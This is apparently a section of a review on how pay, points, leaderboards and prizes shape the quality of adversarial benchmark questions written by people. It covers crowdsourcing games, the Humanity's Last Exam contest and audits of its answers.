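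### Paying more for confident mistakes

A flat bonus pays the same for a trivial mistake as for a serious one. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried to fix this by asking crowdworkers to find web pages that a model misclassified, and paying them more when the model was more confident in its error. They used two models, one that detected hate speech and one that detected adult content, to help advertisers avoid both.

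The researchers most wanted hateful pages that the model confidently judged harmless, because an ordinary check would rarely find them. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the model misses 5% of those, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the model had misjudged. Separately recruited judges decided what was on each page, so workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed workers the model's answer immediately and awarded provisional points, which turned into cash once the judges agreed.

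Workers soon noticed that harmless pages the model flagged as hateful were much easier to find than hateful pages it missed, so they submitted the harmless ones. Others cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the model was wrong. The researchers then split the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error. In the task for missed hateful pages, the system could immediately reject any page that the model clearly labeled as hateful.

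Finally, they tied the bonus to the model's confidence. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and less confident errors earned proportionally less. Pages that the model classified correctly but with low confidence also earned a small bonus.

With this version, more than 25% of the pages submitted against the adult-content model exposed an error. The usual method, in which people inspected pages sampled evenly across the model's range of confidence scores, found errors in 16%. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. The model had been fully confident in a quarter of the errors that the crowdworkers found, whereas the usual method mostly found cases where it was unsure. Attenberg and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the crowdworkers' finds, and these worked fairly well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns.

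This is good evidence that paying people to hunt for errors can work better than inspecting a sample. It doesn't show that pay linked to confidence works better than a flat bonus, because the researchers never compared the two directly. They described the problems with earlier versions but gave no figures for them, and they changed several features between versions. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a later public challenge that rewarded people for finding images that classifiers got wrong.

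If the confidence rule were used for questions about images, organizers could pay the largest possible bonus for a writer's own mistake. This would happen if the writer miscounted the drawings on the cat's tie, the model was certain of the right number, and the organizers trusted the writer's count. *Beat the Machine* had judges confirm each model error before payment, and such checks are even more necessary under this rule than with a flat bonus.

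### When an ambiguous question pays better

Even a bonus paid only for questions that pass validation can reward bad ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a writer earns $1 for each question that passes and nothing else. A clear question takes four minutes, including failed tries, and passes 90% of the time. An ambiguous one takes one minute and passes 40% of the time. In an hour, the writer would earn on average $13.50 from 15 clear questions or $24 from 60 ambiguous ones. The ambiguous questions would pay more at any bonus size.

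Now suppose each rejected question costs the writer a penalty *p*. Earnings per minute become:

- honest question: (0.90*b* − 0.10*p*)/4 = 0.225*b* − 0.025*p*
- ambiguous question: 0.40*b* − 0.60*p*

Honest and ambiguous questions earn a writer the same hourly pay when the penalty *p* is about 0.30 times the bonus *b*, and honest questions earn more when the penalty is higher. With a $1 bonus and a 50-cent penalty, a writer earns $12.75 an hour from honest questions and $6 from ambiguous ones.

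Stricter validation could replace the penalty. If validators passed fewer than 22.5% of the ambiguous questions, writers would earn more by being honest even without a penalty. At a pass rate of 60%, the penalty would have to be larger than the bonus.

An hourly wage adds the same amount per minute to both strategies, so it doesn't change the break-even penalty. A fee for every submitted question favors the faster strategy. If that fee is as large as the bonus, the break-even penalty is about 1.6*b*.

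The example leaves out a lot. Writers don't know these pass rates, and many would rather do decent work than earn as much as possible per minute. Losing access to future tasks may worry them more than a fine. Validators make mistakes, so a penalty also takes money from honest writers and may drive some of them away. A penalty could also make the questions duller, because writers who fear it may avoid sound but difficult questions, which are probably more likely to be rejected than easy ones.

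### Thirty hours of work for 45 successes

Four minutes is also an optimistic estimate for writing an honest question when the model is strong. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) recorded how long they took to write 100 questions about short passages to fool a leading model. They wrote the questions for a text-only contest at the 2022 workshop on adversarial data collection. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language technology.

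Before validation, they counted 45 successes in nearly 30 hours of combined working time, or about 40 minutes each. A success took 26 minutes for one person working alone, 46 person-minutes for two people together and 74 for three. The elapsed time was around 25 minutes in all three cases, so extra people added almost no speed. They call pairs almost as efficient as working alone, which is true of elapsed time, but paying both people by the hour would cost more per success. They also found working in pairs more engaging and less tedious. These differences are only suggestive, because people weren't assigned to sessions at random and the groups kept changing.

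Practice seems to have helped the specialists. Working alone, they had no successes in the first session, then succeeded 44%, 50% and 61% of the time in the next three. They also rated how confident they were that each question would fool the model, and their ratings agreed with each other only weakly to moderately. If even specialists disagree about what will work, a success bonus probably partly rewards luck.

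Paying writers by success also depends on accurate scoring. The contest software counted the model as right if its answer overlapped enough with the writer's. When the writers asked what a filmmaker was working on, the correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the software accepted the title of the original film. By the writers' count, the software scored 10 of the 55 questions that fooled the model as failures. Under a success bonus, they would have lost payment for those 10.

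Romero Diaz and colleagues learned to ask for complete answers, such as a "full location", because the model tended to give short ones. They admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural, and suggested that future platforms score questions for how natural they sound.

At $15 an hour, the three writers' successes would have cost about $10 each before validation. *Beat the AI* spent about 75 cents per question two years earlier, including training and validation, but it used crowdworkers and weaker models. If the three had earned only a $1 bonus per success, they would have made about $1.50 an hour, and nothing for the first solo session.

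## Points, leaderboards and games

People solve hard puzzles for free when they enjoy them, so some organizers turn question writing into a game. Players can compete for points, a rank and perhaps a prize instead of wages, or paid workers can collect points that the organizer later converts into cash. In both cases, players learn what earns points and do more of it, just as paid writers do with a bonus.

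### Ten pictures, five of which count

In gamified adversarial prompting (GAP), players look for questions about photographs that a vision-language model answers wrongly. Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024) ran the game as a small app inside the messaging service Telegram, and report in *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* that more than 50,000 people joined within weeks. They collected the questions chiefly to train models, not to build a benchmark. Five of the six authors work for Fraction AI, the company behind the platform, so their favorable account is not independent.

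A session consists of ten photographs from COCO, with up to 120 seconds for each. The player asks a question, reads the model's answer and marks it correct or wrong. The player can keep asking questions about the same photograph until they mark an answer wrong.

Five of the ten are easy pictures with no more than two objects. To find the first 1,000 of these, the researchers had the model describe simple photographs and kept the ones it described completely and without mistakes, so it should answer nearly any question about them correctly. For some questions, chosen at random, the software tells the model to include a small mistake in its answer. A player earns 20 points for flagging one of these planted errors and can earn at most 100 per session. The other five pictures are more complex and earn no points, because the organizers don't know which answers are right. Players don't know which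 pictures can earn them points.

So the questions that the organizers want to collect earn no points. The scheme relies on players treating every picture as if it might count toward their score, and on the rule that flagging an answer ends play on that picture. Yadav and colleagues don't give the real rate of planted errors, but suppose half the answers about easy pictures contain one and a player has time for four questions per picture. A player who flags the first answer every time will average 50 points a session, while one who waits for an actual error will catch one on 15 of every 16 easy pictures and average about 94.

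The points reward players for spotting mistakes, but not for asking hard questions. On an easy picture, the model errs because of its instructions, however simple the question is. A player who wants points should therefore ask a question with an obvious answer and wait for a planted error. "What color is the car?" would work, and Yadav and colleagues give it as an example of the kinds of questions in their data. They also list "What is the person doing?", which Sheng and colleagues gave as an example of a bad question.

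A weekly leaderboard ranked the players. There were $150 cash prizes, with rewards for the top three players and for three drawn at random from the top ten, and the company promised cryptocurrency tokens later. The tokens may have attracted people with little interest in the game. About 70% of accounts were inactive in a typical week, and Yadav and colleagues suspect that these included bots set up to qualify for the tokens. Fewer than 3% played more than one session a week. If those shares hold for all 50,000 accounts, about 15,000 people played in a given week and about 1,300 played more than once.

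The players also seemed to fall into two groups. On easy pictures, 35% of them were right in at least 90% of their flags, and 26% were right in at most 10%. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty was about right, but the split could also come from the small number of flags per player. A player can flag at most five easy pictures in a session, and someone who flags only one will score either 0% or 100%.

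### How far to trust a flag

GAP uses the easy pictures to decide which flags on the hard pictures to believe. Call the share of wrong answers *w*, the share of wrong answers that a player flags *h*, and the share of right answers that the player flags by mistake *f*. Out of all answers, a share *hw* is wrong and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *w*) is right and flagged. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a flagged answer really is wrong is

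*hw* / (*hw* + *f*(1 − *w*)).

On easy pictures, the organizers can measure everything in this formula. They count the player's hits and false alarms, and *w* is roughly the rate at which they plant errors, because the model rarely makes mistakes of its own on these pictures. The software recalculates the result as more answers come in and accepts a question about a hard picture when the result is above 0.8.

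This assumes a flag means as much on a hard picture as on an easy one. But the formula depends on *w*, which the organizers control on easy pictures and don't know on hard ones. The table shows how much this matters for two players, one who flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and one who flags 80% and 20%.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that a flag is right, 90%/10% player | Chance that a flag is right, 80%/20% player |
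|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 30% | 79% | 63% |
| 10% | 50% | 31% |
| 5% | 32% | 17% |

The better player easily passes the test if the organizers plant errors in half the answers. But if the model errs on only a tenth of the questions about hard pictures, half of that player's flags on those questions are false, and the software still accepts them all. The model has to be wrong at least 31% of the time for a flag to have an 80% chance of being correct. The rule therefore becomes less reliable as models improve.

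Organizers could correct for this with data the game already collects. Suppose the better player flags 18% of the answers about hard pictures. Then 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.18, so *w* = 10%, and the formula gives the right certainty, 50%. The correction still assumes that people judge crowded scenes as accurately as simple ones, which is doubtful, because someone who reliably spots a planted mistake about a single dog may well miscount the people on a beach.

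Most of the flags in this collection may have been right anyway. Trained staff wrote reference answers for 3,683 accepted questions, using a language model to tidy their wording. MiniCPM, the model that players had been trying to fool, scored an average of 0.147 on 1,000 of these questions, where 1 is fully correct. At most about 15% of its answers can have been fully correct, so most of the questions probably exposed an error, unless many of the reference answers were bad. MiniCPM was a small model in 2024 and probably made plenty of mistakes on crowded pictures. A current leading model would be a much harder test of the rule.

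Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that players may also learn, perhaps without noticing, to recognize the pictures that count. A photograph of one or two objects looks quite different from a crowded room. A player who can tell them apart can flag the first answer about every crowded picture, save up to ten minutes a session and lose no points. The acceptance rule wouldn't catch this because it is based only on behavior on easy pictures. Yadav and colleagues say their manual checks found no such problem, but they give no figures. They also move a hard picture into the easy set once it has produced more than ten useful questions and the model has trained on them, so the two sets should gradually become more alike.

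Planted items are easier to hide when everyone has the same fixed task. *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (2023) describes a game in which players marked signs of lung disease on ultrasound frames. Experts had already marked some of the frames, and players' accuracy on those determined their leaderboard rank and eligibility for cash prizes. All the frames were lung scans, and players learned which ones counted only after submitting an answer. GAP can't copy this directly because its players write their own questions, so nobody can prepare the answers in advance. It therefore needs pictures on which the model is almost always right.

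MiniCPM scored 0.147 on the 1,000 questions before training on the other 2,683, and 0.477 after. It improved on six of ten existing benchmarks and got worse on the other four, mostly by small amounts. Yadav and colleagues didn't train the model on an equal number of ordinary questions or run the game without points, a leaderboard or prizes, so the training result can't show that the game produced better questions than a plain writing task would have.

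### Fooling the model without losing people

*WinoGAViL* has players write one-word clues instead of questions, and it rewards only clues that other people can solve. The rules come from Codenames, a party game. A player called the spymaster sees 5, 6, 10 or 12 pictures, types a word and selects the two to five pictures that fit it. For "werewolf", these might be a puppy and a full moon. A rival model then guesses which pictures the spymaster chose, and so do three other players, called solvers. The model is a small version of CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches a piece of text.

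The score for a guess is the number of pictures that both the spymaster and the guesser chose, divided by the number that either chose. Suppose the spymaster selects three pictures and the model finds one of them but adds two wrong ones. One of the five pictures matches, so the model scores 20%. The spymaster's "fool-the-AI" score is the remaining 80%. A second score, "solvable-by-humans", is the average of the three human solvers' scores.

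Paid workers on Mechanical Turk produced the dataset. Spymasters received 7 cents for writing two clues, plus a bonus for each clue that had a fool-the-AI score of at least 50 and on which the solvers averaged at least 80%. The bonus rose in steps from 3 cents for a score of 50 to 27 cents for a score of 80 or more, so a spymaster could earn up to 61 cents for two clues. Including bonuses, workers averaged $14 an hour.

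As a side effect of the steps, when the spymaster selects two pictures, the clue earns the top bonus only if the model misses both, but when the spymaster selects three, the clue still earns it if the model finds one.

Unlike AdVQA's writers, a WinoGAViL spymaster got only one attempt per clue. The researchers selected clues only by the solvers' results, keeping the 3,568 of 5,982 that had an average of at least 80%, even if the model had solved them too. The dataset should therefore depend less on the quirks of one small model, though it may depend more on the habits of the 18 spymasters who wrote all the clues. Players of the online game alternate between the two roles, but the paid collection had 41 solvers and 18 spymasters among 58 workers, so only one person can have done both.

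| | 5 or 6 pictures | 10 or 12 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New human solvers | 92% | 90% |
| Best model (ViLT) | 55% | 52% |
| Model that spymasters tried to fool | 50% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 34–38% | 17–24% |

The human scores come from people who took no part in the earlier work, which matters because the researchers had kept only clues that the first solvers found easy. With the smaller sets, even the best model did not score far above random guessing.

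The two-sided rule didn't make every cue interesting. When the researchers asked spymasters about the bonus, one admitted to sometimes giving up on a "good" cue and writing a "performance" cue instead, such as "human", "male" or "eyes". These cues satisfied both halves of the rule, since the model almost always got them wrong and people found them easy, but collecting many of them adds little new information. Other spymasters said the bonus made them try harder, and one said it was too small to matter.

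The researchers tested the method by building a second dataset from an existing collection of word associations, with a picture for each word. The game's clues were clearly harder for models. With five or six pictures, the best model scored 55% on the game's clues and 74% on the second dataset, while people scored 92% and 95%. But the people who supplied the word associations saw no pictures, weren't trying to fool a model and earned no bonus, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. The researchers left the effect of the bonus to future work. The public version of the game has a leaderboard, but the paid workers seem to have played without one, since two of them suggested adding it.

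### Point rules in two text games

In GAP and WinoGAViL, players can ask or write whatever they like about the pictures. In the text-only game behind *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) used points to influence what players wrote about as well. A player writes a yes/no question or a statement, a live model answers, and the player marks the answer right or wrong. Each turn comes with a topic and a phrase to use. Given "playing card" and "is capable of", one player wrote that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese.

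Fooling the model earned 5 points, plus 4 for using the topic and 4 for using the phrase. A failed attempt earned 3 points. Players lost 3 points if quality control later rejected the question, and 2 if it kept the question but changed the answer. Every 300 points paid $4.40, or about 1.5 cents a point.

Talmor and colleagues say that the deductions keep players from falsely claiming to have fooled the model. The arithmetic supports this for a question that uses neither the topic nor the phrase. A false claim earns 5 points and loses 2 when the checks correct the answer, which leaves the same 3 points as an honest report. With both the topic and the phrase, a false claim earns 13 points and still leaves 11 after the deduction, if players keep the original points, as the rules seem to imply. Nearly all the questions in the final dataset used the topic, and 86% used the phrase. As a stronger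 safeguard for the data, the researchers dropped everything by players who had 30% or more of their questions thrown out.

Players spent about 30% of their turns as validators, and a tenth of the questions they checked were planted items. They lost 1 point for each wrong answer on a planted item and earned 2 for every other validation. This hardly penalized guessing, because someone who picked "true" or "false" at random would get about half the planted items wrong and still average 1.85 points per validation, compared with 2 for someone who never made a mistake. Here too, exclusion probably did more than points to discourage guessing, since the dataset includes only questions by players who got at least 60% of the planted items right.

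Players wrote 144,682 questions, and 14,343 made it into the dataset. Although 2,537 people took part, 55 of them wrote more than 85% of the final set. Talmor and colleagues put the cost at 17 cents a question, about half that of an earlier dataset without a game. That figure appears to cover every question written, since even the 3 points for a failed attempt cost more than 4 cents. If so, each question kept cost about $1.70.

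They never ran the game without points, but they did change it along the way and report what happened:

- After they added a chart of each player's recent results, the share of questions that beat the model rose from 26.8% in the ten days before to 35% in the ten days after.
- After they began notifying players of rejected questions and introduced the 3-point deduction, validators agreed with the player's answer more often, by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions also became easier. One strong model's accuracy on them rose from 66% to almost 70%.
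- As they retrained the model in the loop on the players' questions, the accuracy of the best models on new questions fell from 74% to 66%.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and the players and the model in the loop may have changed at the same time. The second change is the most informative about incentives, because it moved two measures of quality in opposite directions. Talmor and colleagues think players became reluctant to write questions that validators might find too hard, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the notices from that of the penalty.

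In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), which is also text only, the opponent is another person. A player reads a Wikipedia page and writes a true or false claim that should be hard to judge. A second player, the voter, sees two claims by different writers and must pick the false one within two minutes. The voter starts with 120 points and loses one each second. Each piece of evidence the voter asks to see takes away another 30. If the voter picks correctly, the writers get the points the voter gave up. For example, a voter who asks for one piece of evidence and answers after 20 seconds keeps 70 points and gives up 50.

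If the voter picks wrongly, nobody earns anything from the vote, because a claim that fools people may simply be faulty. Authors do best with claims that voters get right after a struggle. However, this rule is looser than WinoGAViL's 80% minimum, since a claim that fools more people can still earn more. Suppose 95% of voters get one claim right after giving up 40 points, and 60% get another right after giving up 90. The author would average 38 points from the first and 54 from the second. In practice, voters picked wrongly about 20% of the time. Authors also earned points when voters liked their claims, the only reward for being interesting in these four games.

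Some players were paid, but Eisenschlos and colleagues didn't link pay to speed or accuracy because they feared outside rewards would distort players' motivation. They compared the 12,968 claims only with FEVER, an older dataset of claims about Wikipedia. A model given the claims without any evidence classified 79% correctly in FEVER and 62% in *Fool Me Twice*, where guessing would get about half right. The new claims evidently contain fewer clues to whether they are true, but FEVER's writers had a different task and instructions, so the points may not be the reason.

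| Game | What earns points or a bonus | What reduces or cancels them | Link to money | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (images) | Catching planted errors | A false flag ends the picture | Prizes for top ranks | The model before and after training |
| WinoGAViL (images) | Fooling the model | No bonus if solvers average below 80% | Small fee plus bonus | Dataset made from word associations |
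| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (text) | Fooling the model, using set words, validating | Deductions after quality control | $4.40 per 300 points | Before and after changes to the game |
| Fool Me Twice (text) | Making voters use time and evidence | Nothing if the voter is wrong | Some pay, not linked to results | An older dataset |

None of the four teams compared its game with a version that had no points or no leaderboard.

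### Newer image games have models as players

Most image games from 2025 and 2026 don't ask people to write questions. *Can They Dixit?* (2025) tests vision-language models by having them play Dixit, a card game with another two-sided rule. A storyteller picks one of six pictures and describes it in a phrase, and the other players try to find that picture among several. The storyteller earns 3 points if some but not all of them find it, and nothing otherwise. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses the same rule in a game called Visual Allusions.

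This rule would work poorly for human solvers of a benchmark question, because it awards points only when at least one of them fails. WinoGAViL avoids the problem by making the model the player who is supposed to fail.

In *Vision-Zero* (2025), models train by playing a game against one another. They take turns describing their pictures, and a "spy" has to give a description that fits a picture it hasn't seen. The game needs no human writers, but no person checks whether the descriptions are fair. In *Train the Spire* (2026), a human player labels images to train classifiers rather than trying to fool a model with questions.

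### What points do in image labeling

The missing comparison has been made for a simpler task. In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) had people type descriptive tags for 15 abstract paintings. One group saw a score that rose by 100 for every tag, one saw levels to reach, one saw a leaderboard, and a control group saw none of these. The first three groups all produced more tags than the control group, especially those with levels or a leaderboard. The tags were not measurably better, and people found the task no more interesting.

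An earlier experiment by Mekler's group had more encouraging results. According to *Gamification Absolved?* (2014), the groups with points, levels or a leaderboard again produced more tags, and a smaller share of those tags were nonsensical. *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* cites a project by Feyisetan and colleagues in which game elements made image labeling cheaper and more accurate.

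These experiments are closer to GAP than the text games are in that people looked at pictures. But a tag takes a few seconds and needs no hidden right answer, and nobody in Mekler's experiments could earn points by falsely claiming that a model had made a mistake. More tags are also useful in themselves, while more questions help only if enough of them are sound. If points make people write questions faster but no better, the organizer mostly gets more questions to check.

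*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) reports conflicting results on leaderboards in paid crowdsourcing. In some experiments, all-time leaderboards improved the work only at first, because people who joined late saw that they couldn't catch up and did worse. In another, a leaderboard improved quality only when workers knew that the top ten would receive a bonus. GAP's weekly ranking came with prizes and should give latecomers a better chance, but a player could reach the top without ever asking a hard question.

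There is plenty of research on such systems, but little of it shows what works. *Quest for quality* (Krohmann, Rank and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 articles on games for labeling AI training data and judged knowledge of how to design them largely immature. Most of the articles presented another working system, specific to its own task and players. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, a project from November 2026, had people label how far one could see in outdoor camera images while a shared display showed the group's progress. The project measured how long people took part, how fast they worked and how well they agreed, but it doesn't present those sessions as evidence of the display's effects.

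## Prize contests and the rules for winning them

A prize contest pays a few writers a lot and most of them nothing. It can attract people who would never write questions for $15 an hour, but the organizers need a way to decide which questions are best. They can judge the questions themselves, as the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) did, or base the result on how people and models answer.

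### Half a million dollars for questions that models fail

HLE is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. About 350 of them (14%) require understanding an image. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran the contest for these questions with Scale AI, a company that produces training data for AI models. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced the contest on September 16, and the Center for AI Safety's page of the same title listed a November 1 deadline.

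The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, so each tier would get half of the $500,000. The call listed a question's quality or its novelty compared with other entries as possible criteria for prizes, but gave no scoring formula. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI funded the prizes, organizers from both groups judged the entries, and neither group's employees or current contractors could win.

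Writers also competed for academic credit. Anyone with an accepted question could become a coauthor of the resulting paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed higher. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) credits the combination of prizes and authorship with attracting qualified experts. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

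The cash prizes encourage writers to make a single question outstanding, while the offer of authorship encourages them to get as many questions accepted as possible. An adequate question earns no money but still counts toward the writer's place in the author list. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, so only 4% could win money, and the prize pool averaged $38 per question reviewed.

Authorship alone may have been enough to attract good questions. After HLE's first release, the organizers reopened the contest, received thousands more submissions, and judged the new questions similar in difficulty and quality to the old ones. Phan and colleagues list this round's contributors as authors but mention no new prizes, though there may have been some. HLE was also well known by then, so the two rounds aren't a fair comparison.

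The call asked for questions that only specialists could answer. It strongly encouraged writers to have at least five years of technical experience or to be doctoral students or above. As a rule of thumb, a question was probably too easy if a random undergraduate could understand it. HLE therefore drops the usual requirement that adversarial questions be easy for people. It still requires a single correct answer, and the call told writers to avoid trick questions.

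Before anyone could submit a question, the software tested it on several models. Image questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. If the question called for a short written answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since it might have guessed. These rules are much stricter than WorldBench's, which required only one of three or four models to fail.

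GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the writer's. The software logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged the writer to change details such as the number of answer choices. Such changes make lucky guesses less likely, but they also give the models another chance to answer wrongly by luck. Although every question had been tested on o1, it got 8% of the finished benchmark right, partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

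Reviewers had instructions to turn images into text wherever possible, because models often do better with text. The remaining images should be hard to put into words, though there seem to be exceptions. One sample question shows an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script, and asks for a translation. The question also spells out the inscription in Latin letters, so an expert may not need the picture. It might not count as a question about an image under the standard that Sheng and colleagues set for AdVQA, the visual counterpart of AdvQA.

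### Three to five minutes per question

Each submission received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who scored it from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In a second round, organizers and selected reviewers chose which questions to keep. The 13,000 submissions shrank to 6,000 candidates. From these, the organizers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting models that had memorized the public questions.

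The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review. Reviewers were supposed to check that the writer's answer made sense as a possible response, but didn't have to verify it if that would take more than five minutes. Because the questions are meant to require graduate-level knowledge, this exception probably covers most of the benchmark. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), still says that reviewers weren't expected to verify solutions fully, but leaves out the five-minute limit.

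Proper checking would have been expensive. If two experts had each spent an hour on each of the 2,500 public questions, the work would have taken 5,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost as much as the entire prize pool. Finding two willing experts for every subject would also have been difficult. Still, the organizers could have spent some of the prize money on checking fewer questions more carefully.

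After the release, Phan and colleagues opened a bug bounty, a program that invites the public to report errors, and checked each report with the question's author when appropriate. They also removed questions that a model could answer easily with a web search. They don't say how much the bounty paid or how many questions it led them to change.

### What the audits found

The best-known outside audit of Humanity's Last Exam came from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse examined 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches research papers. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder gives the more exact figure in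 its headline, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The organizers' own estimate is lower. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, and the question writers could respond when a student disagreed with them. The organizers used this sample to identify common problems, such as answers that depend on rounding, and revised or removed similar questions. A second sample of 200 gave a disagreement rate of 15.4%. Given the sample size, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 11% and 21%, or 275 to 525 questions.

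Phan and colleagues also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions in reply to FutureHouse, and found disagreement on about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that several experts should look at each question, because one reviewer may know of an old paper that the others have missed. They add that some questions come from the writer's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check, and that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option instead of a perfect answer.

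The point about multiple experts is good. The point about private experiments is weaker, because the paper's solutions are also supposed to be unambiguous and easy to verify. An answer that only its writer can confirm doesn't meet that standard, even if it is right. The writers who defended their questions also had an interest in the outcome, since they could be listed as authors and may have won prizes. They probably corrected some mistaken objections, but they may also have talked reviewers out of some sound ones.

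Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed physics questions with reliable answers for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well models spot errors in reasoning. They began with 228 questions from HLE and removed any that had images, were multiple-choice, or didn't need several steps of physical reasoning. Of the 99 left, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The lead author had also contributed to HLE, so hostility to the benchmark is unlikely to explain this finding.

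The 16 leave out some kinds of faulty question. Yeadon and colleagues later dropped 11 questions, some because they were badly specified and others because they had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard. They kept another 14 questions with corrected answers, so 25 of the 99, about a quarter, had some fault.

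In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models each attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed without changes. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

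The share of HLE that is wrong may be lower than 73%, because some of the 689 may be good questions that the team couldn't verify. It attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, which left out engineering, the humanities and miscellaneous subjects, about 22% of the benchmark (550 questions). The team also examined the writers' explanations, which can be flawed even when the final answer is right.

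The change in model scores gives a rough estimate of how many questions had a serious error. On average, models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the seriously flawed ones made up between 18% and 33% of those scored, with a middle estimate of about a quarter. However, the experts could see the models' answers while correcting the questions, which may have biased some corrections toward those answers and inflated the gains. Most of the team works for Alibaba, which develops its own models, though the corrections should help its competitors too.

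| Audit | Questions checked | Who checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, all subjects | 200, after earlier fixes | Students, with replies from writers | 15.4% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health | A subset | Several experts per question | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| FutureHouse | 321, text only | AI literature search and experts | About 29% contradicted by published research |
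| Yeadon and colleagues, physics | 99, text only | The research team | 16 wrong reference answers |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts, with help from models | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The audits used different definitions of an error, so their results can't be averaged. But even the lowest estimate implies hundreds of faulty questions in a benchmark where the best models scored under 10% when it was first released.

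They also provide little information about the image questions. None of the headline figures above is specific to those questions, and FutureHouse and Yeadon's team excluded them. A random sample of 200 HLE questions would contain only about 28 with images, and if four of those were faulty, the true rate of faulty image questions could be anywhere from 6% to 32%. The work by Zhai and colleagues is more promising because it covers every image question and treats the picture as part of the problem. Their release labels each question separately, so other researchers could use it to calculate a rate for image questions.

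### Did the prize cause the errors?

The most direct reason errors survived is that the reviews were short. A reviewer who doesn't work through the solution can catch a vague question or a badly formatted answer, but will usually miss a wrong number at the end of a long derivation. Short reviews can't explain why so many wrong answers reached the reviewers.

The filter probably accounts for at least some of the errors. Ríos traces them to the way HLE selected its questions. Here too, a writer's mistake could pass for a model's failure. Models gained 30 to 40 points on corrected questions, which fits this explanation because it means HLE had often marked correct answers wrong. But these models were newer than the ones in the filter, and none of the audits sampled the questions that the filter had rejected. If errors were just as common in those questions, the filter would not be the cause.

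There is much less evidence about the prize. A writer with weak questions had little chance of winning money, because the judges were looking for the best 550. That writer could still reasonably submit many questions in the hope that a few would pass and earn authorship. Consistent with this, the organizers found in their first audit that submissions from writers with low acceptance rates were among the common sources of imprecise questions. Those writers may have been seeking authorship, or they may have been worse at writing questions.

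To measure how a prize affects error rates, a study could randomly offer some experts a chance at a prize and others a fixed fee, then have the same reviewers check all the questions without knowing which group wrote them. HLE did not run this test. Comparing the error rates of its winning and losing questions wouldn't be a substitute, because the judges picked the winners for their quality. The short reviews and the filter are both plausible causes of HLE's errors, but the effects of the prize and of authorship are unknown.

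### Item response theory

A contest could avoid some of these problems by having people answer the questions before it awards prizes. The share of people who answer correctly isn't enough to judge a question, because a difficult question and a badly written one might both have a success rate of 30%, so it also helps to know which people got it right.

Item response theory, a method that test designers use for school and professional exams, takes this into account. The version in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, the text-only study by Sung and colleagues, gives each person or model a skill *β*. Each question has a difficulty *θ* and a discriminability *γ*. The chance of a correct answer is

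1 / (1 + *e*^(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*))).

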